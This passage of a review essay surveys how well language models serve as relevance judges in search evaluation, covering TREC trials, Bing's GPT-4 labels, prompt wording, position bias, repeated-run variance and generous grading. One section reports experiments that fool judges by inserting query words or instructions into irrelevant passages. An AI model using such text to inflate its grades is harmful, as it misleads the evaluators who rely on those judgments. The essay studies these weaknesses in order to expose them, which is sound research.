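| Judge model | Kappa on four grades | Kappa on two grades | Tau for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.946 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.931 |
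| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.868 |

GPT-4o has the best labels but only the fourth-best tau. The difference in tau between it and Llama-3.3-70B amounts to about ten of the 595 pairs of systems, so it may well be noise. FLAN-T5-large's four-grade labels are barely better than chance, yet they put the systems in nearly the right order, though it did worse on the 2020 data, where its tau was 0.72. A tau near 0.9 is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because some systems are so much better than others that even a very poor judge can tell them apart.

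### The TREC 2024 trial

The largest test of replacing human assessors took place during the 2024 evaluation itself. Earlier studies had relabelled old collections, whose human labels might have been in the models' training data. For the 2024 evaluation, the organisers collected new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the teams submitted their 77 runs. They then produced labels in four ways. The last column gives tau on nDCG@20 between the ranking from each set of human or part-human labels and the ranking from UMBRELA's labels for the same queries:

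| Procedure | Queries | Passages judged by people, per query | Tau with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: assessors label the whole pool | 27 | 332 | 0.890 |
| Filtered: assessors label only what UMBRELA graded 1 or higher, without seeing its grades | 29 | 188 | 0.885 |
| Post-edited: as above, but assessors see the grades and may change them | 30 | 195 | 0.867 |
| Automatic: UMBRELA alone | 301 | 0 | |

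All the tau values for nDCG@100 and recall in the top 100 were between 0.92 and 0.94. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for comparing systems in evaluations of this kind.

They also conclude that partial human involvement isn't worth its cost. If the assessors' work had improved the labels, the rankings from filtered and post-edited labels should have been closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's was, but no such difference appeared. However, UMBRELA and the manual assessors labelled the same 27 queries, while the filtered and post-edited labels cover other queries. Changing the queries alters a ranking of systems even when the labels are perfect. This put the hybrid procedures at a disadvantage, which could easily have hidden a modest benefit from the human work.

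The trial also lacks a second set of human labels for the same queries, because Upadhyay and colleagues had neither the time nor the budget to collect one. So we can't say whether two groups of assessors would have reached a value higher than 0.89 on this data.

The master's thesis *LLM-Based Frameworks for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Upadhyay, 2026) summarises the trial as a deployment on 301 queries with a tau of at least 0.86. UMBRELA labelled all 301, but each tau was calculated from only the 27 to 30 queries that people also labelled.

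### The best systems

Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the same data and disagree with the conclusion. Researchers mostly use test collections to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so they looked at how well the two rankings agree near the top:

| Systems compared, best by human labels | Tau | Share of pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
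| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Among the top 20 systems, that is about 46 of 190 pairs. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels, and the one ranked first by human labels came sixth with UMBRELA's. Clarke and Dietz also show by simulation that agreement drops further when systems use UMBRELA to reorder their own results.

The low tau may not be caused by UMBRELA. The top 20 systems have similar scores, so almost any change in the labels, including a change of human assessor, would reorder many of them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be statistical noise, as there were only 27 queries and no error bars. Choosing the top 20 by their human scores adds to the problem, because some systems will have made the list by luck with those particular labels.

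The tau of 0.51 shows that the overall 0.89 comes largely from easy comparisons between strong and weak systems. Someone claiming a new state of the art therefore can't rely on the 0.89, whichever set of labels caused the disagreement. The lower figure doesn't show that human assessors would have done better.

### Statistical significance

Researchers usually support such a claim with a significance test. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, checked whether GPT-4's labels lead to the same test results as human labels. They used TREC's passage evaluations from 2019 to 2023. Assessors had labelled 43 to 82 queries per year, and GPT-4 had labelled between 146 and 618 others. For every pair of systems, Otero and colleagues tested whether the difference in nDCG was significant at the 5% level, first with the human labels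 and then with GPT-4's:

| Result with human labels | Significant with GPT-4's labels, all queries | Significant with GPT-4's labels, equal number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 92–98% | 83–94% |
| Not significant | 54–94% | 36–67% |

The ranges cover the five years. Otero and colleagues call the results in the second row false positives and consider the rate far too high. The rate is high partly because GPT-4's judgments cover more queries, which lets a test detect smaller differences. The rate therefore falls when the numbers of queries are equal.

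The remaining 36 to 67% is still hard to interpret. The human and GPT-4 labels never cover the same query, and two groups of human assessors with different queries would also get different test results, though nobody measured how different. A non-significant result on 43 queries also doesn't mean that two systems are equally good, so some of the "false" positives may be real differences that the human labels were too few to detect. The comparison shows only that significant results from GPT-4's labels often aren't significant with human labels on other queries. That is enough reason not to base a claim of progress on GPT-4's labels alone, but it doesn't establish how often they lead to wrong conclusions.

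Otero and colleagues also found large changes for individual systems. On the 2020 data, 78% of runs changed position when ranked by nDCG, and across all years and measures a few moved by more than 40 places. The overall tau on nDCG was 0.80 to 0.90, so a developer's system could be badly misplaced even when the ranking as a whole looks sound.

### The measure of search quality

Most of these results use nDCG, and the choice of measure makes a difference. *NormasTCU* ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels, using four measures. Precision is the share of the top ten results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. The table gives tau with the ranking from the experts' averaged labels:

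| Measure | Six combinations of model and prompt | Four individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top ten | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall in the top ten | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |

Precision and recall treat every document as either relevant or not, so when a lenient judge marks a borderline document as relevant, the score changes as much as it would for a perfect answer. When each query has few relevant documents, a handful of these errors is enough to change the ranking of the systems.

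I would be careful about concluding from the table that a model is a safer choice than a single expert, although the table seems to show this and *NormasTCU* suggests as much for cases where only one annotator is available. The experts' results are distorted in two opposite directions. Two of the experts left 87 and 99 pairs unjudged, which probably explains some of their very low taus. But each expert's labels are also part of the average that serves as the reference, which raises all four experts' taus. The two experts who judged nearly everything scored 0.92 and 0.94 on nDCG@10, as good as or better than any model.

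The model with the smallest errors on single documents, DeepSeek-V3.2, again did not give the best rankings. GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4 did better by mean reciprocal rank. Jev's labels produced taus of 0.90 to 0.93 on this collection and the legislative one. All of these results come from small sets of systems. With 15 systems, a tau of 0.92 means that about four of the 105 pairs are swapped, and eight of the 15 systems are versions of the same keyword method.

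### Bing's comparison with real searchers

TREC's assessors often have to guess what a searcher wanted. Microsoft has better data for its search engine Bing, because some searchers labelled results for their own searches as good, neutral or bad. Thomas and colleagues describe a set of these gold labels with about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in about ten languages. A labeller is more accurate the more often its labels put the searcher's preferred result first. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of Bing's offline evaluation since late 2022.

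| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

The staff in this comparison are mostly scientists and engineers who work on search metrics, so GPT-4 did better than people who know the task well, at 1/160 of the cost. This result is the strongest evidence for LLM judges because the standard is the searcher's own view.

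Microsoft also has trained assessors relabel a sample every week, and a team investigates any change in the rate or pattern of their disagreement with the model. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. Thomas and colleagues report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step.

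Outsiders can check almost none of this because the gold labels, the winning prompt and the version of GPT-4 are all private. The researchers work for the company that built the system, and they report only relative accuracies, without margins of error. If typical crowd workers were right 60% of the time, +28% and +24% would mean about 77% for GPT-4 and 74% for staff, but the true baseline could be quite different. Microsoft also chose the prompt by how well it matched gold labels, an advantage the staff didn't have, and Thomas and colleagues don't say whether they kept separate data for the final comparison.

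Many of the gold labels came from Microsoft's employees and contractors during their normal searches. Microsoft chose the mix of cases to cover areas of concern, so the cases aren't a random sample of Bing's traffic. The labels also came with descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on ordinary queries, which lack them.

### TREC 2025 and current practice

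In 2025, TREC made relevance judgment a separate task, in which teams submitted labels for passages instead of ranked lists. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the evaluation, which includes comparing systems' labels with human judgments using measures such as kappa.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes an evaluation of systems that predict which language models can answer a question. The organisers had planned for NIST's assessors to grade the models' responses. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded the responses against them. This is easier than judging relevance from a query alone, because the judge has a correct answer to compare with.

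Researchers who need relevance labels for other purposes often still use GPT-4o. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (November 2026) uses it to grade the top 20 documents per query on UMBRELA's scale. The paper validates the labels with a blinded audit and by checking whether they rank search methods in the same order as existing labels do. On one dataset the order matched perfectly (a tau of 1), but the comparison had only three methods, and a random order would match one time in six.

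## Experiments that change the prompt, the order or the model

A published kappa usually comes from one prompt, one judge model and one run. To test how much it depends on those choices, researchers keep the documents fixed and change something that shouldn't affect relevance, such as the wording of the instructions. If the labels change, they partly reflect the set-up.

### Templates and paraphrases

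Thomas and colleagues built the 32 prompts that gave GPT-4 kappas from 0.20 to 0.64 by switching five optional features on and off. On average, the features had these effects:

| Feature | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness | +0.21 |
| Narrative explaining which documents count | +0.06 |
| Short description of the need | +0.01 |
| "Search quality rater" role | −0.04 |
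| Five simulated judges | −0.13 |

The researchers had expected the role and the simulated judges to help. They suspect that the separate scores helped by splitting the task into steps, and that other criteria might have worked as well.

They then reworded the best prompt 42 times without changing its design. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, so the 0.64 for the original wording is best read as one sample from this range. One version that reached 0.72 calls the grades "no match", "some match" and "great match", and nothing in its text explains why it should do better than the original. Workers in a controlled lab had reached 0.58 on documents from the same collection, so the choice of wording alone can put GPT-4 above or below them.

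A developer who has some human labels can still use them to choose a prompt. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the paraphrase that did best on one half beat the original wording on the other half. The two halves share most of their queries, though, so this doesn't show that the winning prompt would also be best on new queries or with another model.

*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* tested prompts from 12 researchers and 12 language models. With GPT-4o as the judge, prompts for graded judgments gave a mean kappa of 0.215 whether people or models wrote them, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. For yes-or-no prompts, the mean was 0.43 when models wrote them and 0.27 when people did. The standard deviation for the people's yes-or-no prompts was about 0.31, which suggests that some of them hardly worked.

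The paper describes yes-or-no and pairwise prompts as the least sensitive to wording, but its table shows the opposite for human-written prompts with all three judge models.

### Tone and persona

The newest prompt experiment, *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), varies only how politely the prompt addresses the model. It keeps the same grading rubric and changes the text around it, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to effusive gratitude. It tests five levels of politeness, with three wordings each, on eight judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

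For six of the eight judges, neither rude nor very polite prompts changed the average kappa by more than 0.023. The clearest exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose kappa rose by about 0.05 with both. With a neutral prompt, its average grade was 0.54 higher than the human assessors'. Rude and very polite prompts both made it grade more strictly, which brought its grades closer to theirs.

Zhang and Li argue that tone mostly changes how strict a judge is, and that kappa rises or falls depending on whether the change brings the judge closer to the human standard. To test this, they measured the shift in strictness on half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half. The two had a rank correlation of −0.68, so kappa tended to fall when a judge moved away from the human average. A higher kappa after rewording therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge has become better at telling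 documents apart. DeepSeek's shift would have lowered kappa for a judge that was already too strict.

In one exception to this pattern, a very polite wording cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, while two other equally polite wordings did not. An evaluator who happened to choose that wording would have concluded that Gemini was a poor judge.

The rankings changed less than the grades. No tone changed a judge's average nDCG@10 by more than 0.011, but tau with the ranking from the neutral prompt fell as low as 0.74, so the order changed a fair amount with little effect on quality. The rude wrappers also discouraged explanations, so the experiment didn't completely isolate tone.

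In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) varied the persona that the model was told to adopt. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the personas included a single parent campaigning for education reform and a designer of nightclub interiors. Six models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, graded summaries of the documents at temperature 0.

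Most grades given under a persona stayed close to those from the standard UMBRELA prompt, and the differences were mainly in strictness. The larger models still ranked search systems in much the same order, while the smaller ones were less stable. We would expect stable rankings if a persona makes a model stricter or more lenient on all documents alike. Such a shift matters more for estimating how many retrieved documents are relevant than for ranking systems.

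### Writing down the information need

Some changes to a prompt ought to affect the labels, such as adding a description of what the searcher wanted. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write the descriptions and narratives that TREC's 2019 and 2020 queries lack, then gave these to four open judge models.

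The judges agreed with each other more often. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 data and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 data. The share of passages the judges graded 1 or higher fell from 71% to 60% on the 2019 data and from 63% to 51% on the 2020 data, closer to the human assessors' 44% and 32%.

Agreement with people depends on what the writing model had to work from. These are the kappas between the human labels and those of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on all grades:

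| Information need given to the judge | Robust 2004 | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original from TREC | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Written by a model from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Written from the query, one relevant and one irrelevant document | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The 2019 and 2020 data originally include only the query, while the Robust collection has full descriptions and narratives written by the assessors themselves. Replacing those with ones a model guessed from the query cut kappa almost in half. On the 2019 data, using the model's guess gave slightly lower agreement with people than using the query alone.

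A model that sees only the query has no other information about the searcher. It can write a narrative that commits to one interpretation, which makes judges more consistent, but that interpretation may be wrong. The clear gains on the TREC 2019 and 2020 data came from also showing the model a relevant and an irrelevant document, which somebody has to label first. Keller and colleagues recommend writing out the need whenever no human version exists. That seems sensible to me if a few labelled examples are available, but the case for writing it from the query alone is much weaker.

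### Swapping two passages

A pairwise judge should choose the same passage whichever comes first. Suppose it chooses the pond passage when that comes first, but the forum post when the order is swapped. It has then picked the first position both times, so its choices don't show which passage is more relevant.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured how often this happens with four small open models. Human grades determined which passage in each pair was better, and the models had to choose one, with no option to call a tie. The results on TREC's 2019 passages were:

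| Judge | Right in both orders | Contradicts itself | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 36% | 8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 51% | 45% | 4% |

The reported contradiction rates range from 24% to 45% across both years of data. The 24% figure, for Llama on the 2020 data, is probably an error, because the three outcomes would then add up to only 94%. A rate of 30% would bring the total to 100%.

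Running each pair in only one order would hide these contradictions. A contradictory pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single run in random order would get half of them right. Qwen was right in both orders on 51% of pairs and contradicted itself on 45%, so it would score about 73%. The same calculation puts all four models between 72% and 74%, although their contradiction rates differ by up to 13 percentage points. When Qwen gave the same answer in both orders, it was right 93% of the time.

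The probability that a model assigns to its choice doesn't identify the unreliable verdicts. In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders. A model with no real preference should have given each option a probability near 0.5.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count contradictions as ties, which doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order needs no extra calls and prevents a passage from always benefiting from its position, but it leaves an arbitrary winner where judging both orders would record a tie.

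Larger models give more consistent verdicts, at least when they compare answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 12 to 15% of those from the much stronger MiniMax models.

Grading each document in a separate call prevents the other documents from influencing its score. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) points out that human assessors may raise their standards after seeing a better document, whereas a model given one document per call has no access to the others. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann put several documents in one call while developing their archive search tool, the models ranked the sources against each other instead of applying the rubric. Their final prompt asks for independent grades,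 which made the scores more consistent across batches.

### Replacing the judge model

Two models can rank documents similarly but give them different scores. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral Large grade the same 30 readers' letters from 1 to 10. The correlation between scores was above 0.96 for every pair of models. Claude's and DeepSeek's scores were within one point on every letter, but Claude's and Mistral's were that close on only 27% of the letters.

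Mistral's lowest score was 5. It gave a 5 to a 1971 letter about economic competition from Japan, even though it wrote that the text had no connection to technology. The other three models gave the letter a 1 or 2.

An invented example shows what this does to a filter that keeps every letter with a score of 7 or more:

| Letter | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
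| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 5 |

The judges rank the letters identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but a historian would keep only A using the strict judge's scores and A, B and C using the lenient judge's. A historian who switched from the strict judge to the lenient one halfway through a project would see a sudden rise in letters judged relevant, caused by the change of model rather than by the archive.

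Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann suggest keeping a fixed percentage of the letters instead. Keeping the top 40% would select A and B under either judge. This works for comparing letters within one search, but it would also keep 40% of a batch in which nothing was relevant. They also warn that the high correlations are partly due to the small sample, which included clear-cut cases at both ends. With borderline letters, the judges would probably disagree more about the order too.

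The best judge for one collection may not be the best for another. Keller and colleagues found that switching from gpt-oss-120b to Qwen3-30B raised kappa with human labels by about 0.15 on the Robust collection and lowered it by about 0.07 on the 2019 and 2020 passages. They also ran Thomas and colleagues' best prompt on eleven open models. Nine matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. The worst got 0.24, with 1,515 failed outputs for the 3,000 documents, so formatting problems may explain much of its low kappa.

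*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the effect of the judge model on a study's conclusions as largely unexplored, especially when the study compares good systems that perform similarly. A judge's leniency alone can change an nDCG score, so a team that upgrades its judge needs to rescore its old systems before claiming an improvement.

### Repeating the same call

A language model normally picks its output at random according to the probabilities it computes, and the temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely option. If a judge gives a passage a 2 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45, two runs at temperature 1 will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). Expected relevance, the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities, would be 2.45 on both runs.

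Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, a model's output sometimes varies between runs. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that in theory it should be identical every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the calculations. If two grades are almost equally likely, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model gives.

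*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) lists this batching as one cause. Another is the design of mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts and may not always use the same ones.

Most studies that run a judge repeatedly on the same input test it on answers rather than retrieved documents. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The median across questions was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight questions per model were above 20%. At temperature 0 the judges were more consistent, but some verdicts still changed.

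These figures are probably higher than they would be for a relevance judge on ordinary documents. Yagubyan chose answers of almost equal quality and randomised their order between runs, so some of the changes came from the order rather than chance. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that judges changed their votes between runs at temperature 0, and attributed this partly to the software that runs the models.

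Lowering the temperature doesn't remove every kind of inconsistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen3 model's intra-pair instability, a measure of inconsistency, was 0.38 on difficult comparisons at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

Computing embeddings involves no random draw. Rounding can still alter the last decimals of a cosine, but this matters only when two documents are almost tied or a score falls right on a cutoff. Replacing the embedding model is a much bigger change. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann switched to a newer one during their project, which requires recomputing the vectors for all of their roughly 200,000 excerpts. Any cosine cutoff also needs resetting, because models differ in their baseline scores. An embedding model usually has no grading prompt to reword, but the wording of the query still affects the results.

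### Repeatable errors

Averaging several runs reduces random variation. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 votes matches the majority of 50 with 95% probability. But a majority vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge were almost perfectly correlated (0.94 to 0.97). For the smallest version, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

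The physics study shows that a judge's marks can be stable but wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 questions using a correct reference solution, a false one or none. Its average error was about 0.11 with the correct solution and 0.36 with the false one, and changing the temperature hardly affected either figure. Checking only whether the marks were repeatable would not have revealed the problem with the false solution.

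Statistics meant to measure reliability without human labels have a related weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard coefficient from educational testing and got 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same material. A perfect judge would therefore have failed the common requirement that reliability be at least 0.7. The coefficient depends heavily on how much the items differ from each other, and a single run of one judge with one prompt isn't enough to separate that effect from the judge's errors.

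Grading with ordinary computer programs removes random variation. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each query. The programs grade passages by looking for particular words and patterns, and the label is the average of the three grades, rounded down. On the TREC data from 2019 to 2021, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read the passages itself.

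The programs give the same labels, mistakes included, on every run. On the 2019 and 2020 data, they gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that assessors had graded 3. In a later collection, a passage for the query *what is cold bridging* explains that heat and cold travel across anything in a wall that isn't insulation. The assessor and Sonnet both graded it 2. All three programs searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage doesn't contain, so the label was 0.

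Agichtein and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that don't use a language model to grade passages. One ranks the passages by BM25 and converts the ranking into grades using fixed proportions, and the other does the same with cosine similarity. Both are as repeatable as the programs. The cosine labels ranked search systems with a tau above 0.85 on the 2019 and 2020 data, despite low agreement on individual passages. The BM25 labels gave a negative tau, which is worse than ranking the systems at random, because systems score higher under them when they retrieve the same passages as BM25. This difference between the methods appears only in the comparison with human labels, and running either method again would not reveal it.

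## Experiments that change the document, and the dispute over generous grading

When an LLM judge and a human assessor disagree about a passage, either could be wrong. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by editing the passage, because they then know how its grade should change. Adding a sentence that answers the query should raise the grade, but adding one that only repeats the query's words should not. Much of this work began because researchers suspected that language models grade too generously.

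### Overrating

Overrating means giving a document a higher grade than the human judge gave it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured it in the four small open models from the swapped-order test, using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. Across TREC's 2019 and 2020 passages, the models overrated 45 to 67% and underrated only 5 to 12%. These are the 2019 figures, with a row added for a judge that picks grades from 0 to 3 at random:

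| Judge | Overrated | Underrated | Average grade compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | +0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | +0.56 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | +0.46 |
| Random grades (calculated) | 55% | 20% | +0.71 |

The random row matters because human grades on this data are low, averaging 0.79, and no judge can underrate a passage graded 0. If the human grade is h, then 3 − h of the four possible grades are higher and h are lower. A random judge therefore overrates (3 − 0.79)/4 = 55% of passages and underrates 0.79/4 = 20%. Three of the models overrate slightly less often than the random judge and underrate only about half as often. Their errors do lean upwards, but the high overrating rates partly reflect how weak these models are as judges.

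Most of the errors were small. Irrelevant passages often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. When the prompt asked for a yes or no instead of a grade, the models overrated 19 to 45% of passages.

The models also assigned about the same probability to their labels whether the labels were right or wrong. On the 2019 data, Qwen's average probability was 0.977 when it correctly labelled a passage relevant and 0.976 when it did so incorrectly. Llama had the largest gap, 0.90 versus 0.88. Discarding low-probability labels would therefore remove few of the mistakes.

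Larger models can grade generously too, as Upadhyay and colleagues found with GPT-4o at TREC 2024. But GPT-4, given the best prompt, was stricter than the assessors on the Robust collection, so overrating depends on the model, the prompt and the documents.

### Shorter, longer and reworded passages

To see what affects the grades, the same team had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages to be shorter, longer, in the active voice or in the passive voice. Gemini then checked whether each version kept the original meaning, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. For each query, each judge regraded up to 20 passages from each grade it had originally given.

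Shortening passages lowered the grades from all four judges. Lengthening them raised grades that had started low but could lower grades that had started high. The active-voice and passive-voice versions had nearly identical effects on the grades.

The result for shorter passages suggests that length itself raises the judges' relevance scores. The evidence would be stronger if a person or another model, rather than Gemini itself, had checked Gemini's summaries, since a summary can keep the general meaning but lose the detail needed to answer the query.

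The result for longer passages is harder to interpret because a passage first graded 0 can only go up and one first graded 3 can only go down, so any rewording that makes the grades vary a little would produce the same pattern. The active and passive versions could serve as a control, because they show how much grades change when the length stays roughly the same.

### Adding one sentence

The next experiment used passages that both the human assessor and the judge had graded irrelevant. The researchers put one sentence at the start of each and had the models grade it again. For *do goldfish grow*, the three versions were:

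| Type of sentence | Goldfish example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the query without its words | "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan…" | Most models gave a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3 |
| Repeats the words without answering | A remark that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Gemma graded these about as highly as real answers, while Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
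| Repeats the whole query | "do goldfish grow" | Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant |

The paper concludes from the first row that the models under-recognise answers that don't share the query's words. That conclusion seems too harsh where the grade was a 2. TREC's definition of a 2 covers an answer buried in other material, and one good sentence in an irrelevant passage fits that definition. Only the lower grades are clear errors, and some human assessors might not know that cyprinids are the carp family either.

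The experiment also lacks a fourth version, in which the added sentence answers the query in the query's own words. Comparing it with the first version would show how much leaving out the query's words lowered the score. As it stands, the irrelevant text around the answer could explain much of the difference between a 2 and a 3.

The results in the other two rows are much harder to excuse, because neither sentence contains an answer. Human error can't explain them either, since both the human and the judge had graded the passages irrelevant before the edit. But the four models differed greatly, so Gemma's failures are weak evidence about a stronger judge.

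### Query words in irrelevant text

The idea of inserting the query comes from *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, which tested nine models available in mid-2024. For each of 53 queries, the researchers made a nonsense passage of 100 random words from a standard sample of American English and inserted the query at a random point. With a basic prompt that contained little more than the grade definitions, GPT-4 gave 14 of the 53 passages (about 26%) a grade of 3.

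Inserting the whole query into a passage inflated GPT-4's grades more often than scattering the query's words through the text. These insertions affected real but irrelevant passages more often than nonsense, though they usually raised the grades of the real passages only to a 1. GPT-4o was much more resistant, especially with nonsense. Inserting instructions also raised some models' grades, but for most of the larger models it was less effective than inserting query words.

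Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, extended this work to whole rankings of search systems and added significance tests. They found that the passages a model wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words than those it correctly rejected. The difference was significant for all nine models, and for GPT-4o the averages were 81% and 71%.

This difference alone doesn't prove that the words caused the errors. The analysis counts passages with a human grade of 1 as not relevant, even though they are on the query's topic. Such passages share more of the query's words and are also easier to mistake for answers. The insertion tests are better evidence because they change only the words.

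A judge's agreement with human labels only partly predicts how well it handles inserted words. Across combinations of model and prompt, kappa with human labels had a correlation of −0.68 with the average error on the inserted-word tests, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation. The basic prompt did well on kappa but left models easier to fool than the longer prompts did, so a developer choosing a prompt by kappa alone could easily pick it.

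*LLMs as Assessors* reports evidence on the other side. Among irrelevant documents, it found weak correlations between Llama-3.1-8B's relevance probabilities and BM25 scores, and it concludes that shared words are not strongly linked to false positives. However, these documents all came from the top 100 of a ranking that combined many search systems. Nearly all of them probably shared many words with the query, and with so little variation in overlap, the correlation could be weak even for a model that would fail an insertion test.

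Alaofi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that matching words influence human assessors. Having people grade the edited passages would show whether matching words influence the models more than they influence people, although a trained assessor seems very unlikely to give random words a 3.

### Which search systems benefit

If shared words raise a judge's grades, search systems that match keywords might benefit. Alaofi and colleagues tested this on 163 runs from TREC's 2021 and 2022 evaluations. Both keyword and neural systems scored higher with the models' labels than with human labels, but the increase for keyword systems was nearly twice as large.

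Part of the reason is that the keyword systems were worse. A weak system returns more irrelevant passages, so it gains more from a judge that grades them generously. Alaofi and colleagues therefore compared the 13 keyword systems from 2021 with five neural systems of similar quality. The keyword systems still gained more under most judges, but GPT-4o favoured the neural ones. They rightly call this inconclusive, since they had only five neural systems to compare.

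The larger gains for weak systems also narrow the gaps between systems. Most judges therefore missed significant differences found with human labels more often than they produced new ones. GPT-4o instead spread the systems further apart than the human labels did. With the more capable models, no pair of systems differed significantly in opposite directions under human and model labels.

### Whether judges can find the relevant text

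A judge can also give the right label for the wrong reason. *LLMs as Assessors* tested this on two collections of Wikipedia articles from INEX, an evaluation series in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each article. The models first had to say whether whole articles were relevant:

| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Highly ranked irrelevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
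| Llama-3.1-8B | 90–94% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 78–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 81–83% |

Llama accepted nearly everything, while the two GPT models missed a large share of the relevant articles. INEX counts an article as relevant if it contains any highlighted text, even one passage in a very long article. So some of the GPT models' apparent strictness may come from overlooking such passages rather than from applying a higher standard.

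In a separate prompt, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini received six worked examples and had to extract the relevant parts of articles known to be relevant. Precision is the share of the extracted text that the assessors had highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model extracted. Averaged over all articles, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.53 to 0.62 and a recall of 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the collection and the examples. Llama had a precision of 0.46 to 0.56 and a recall of 0.60 to 0.71.

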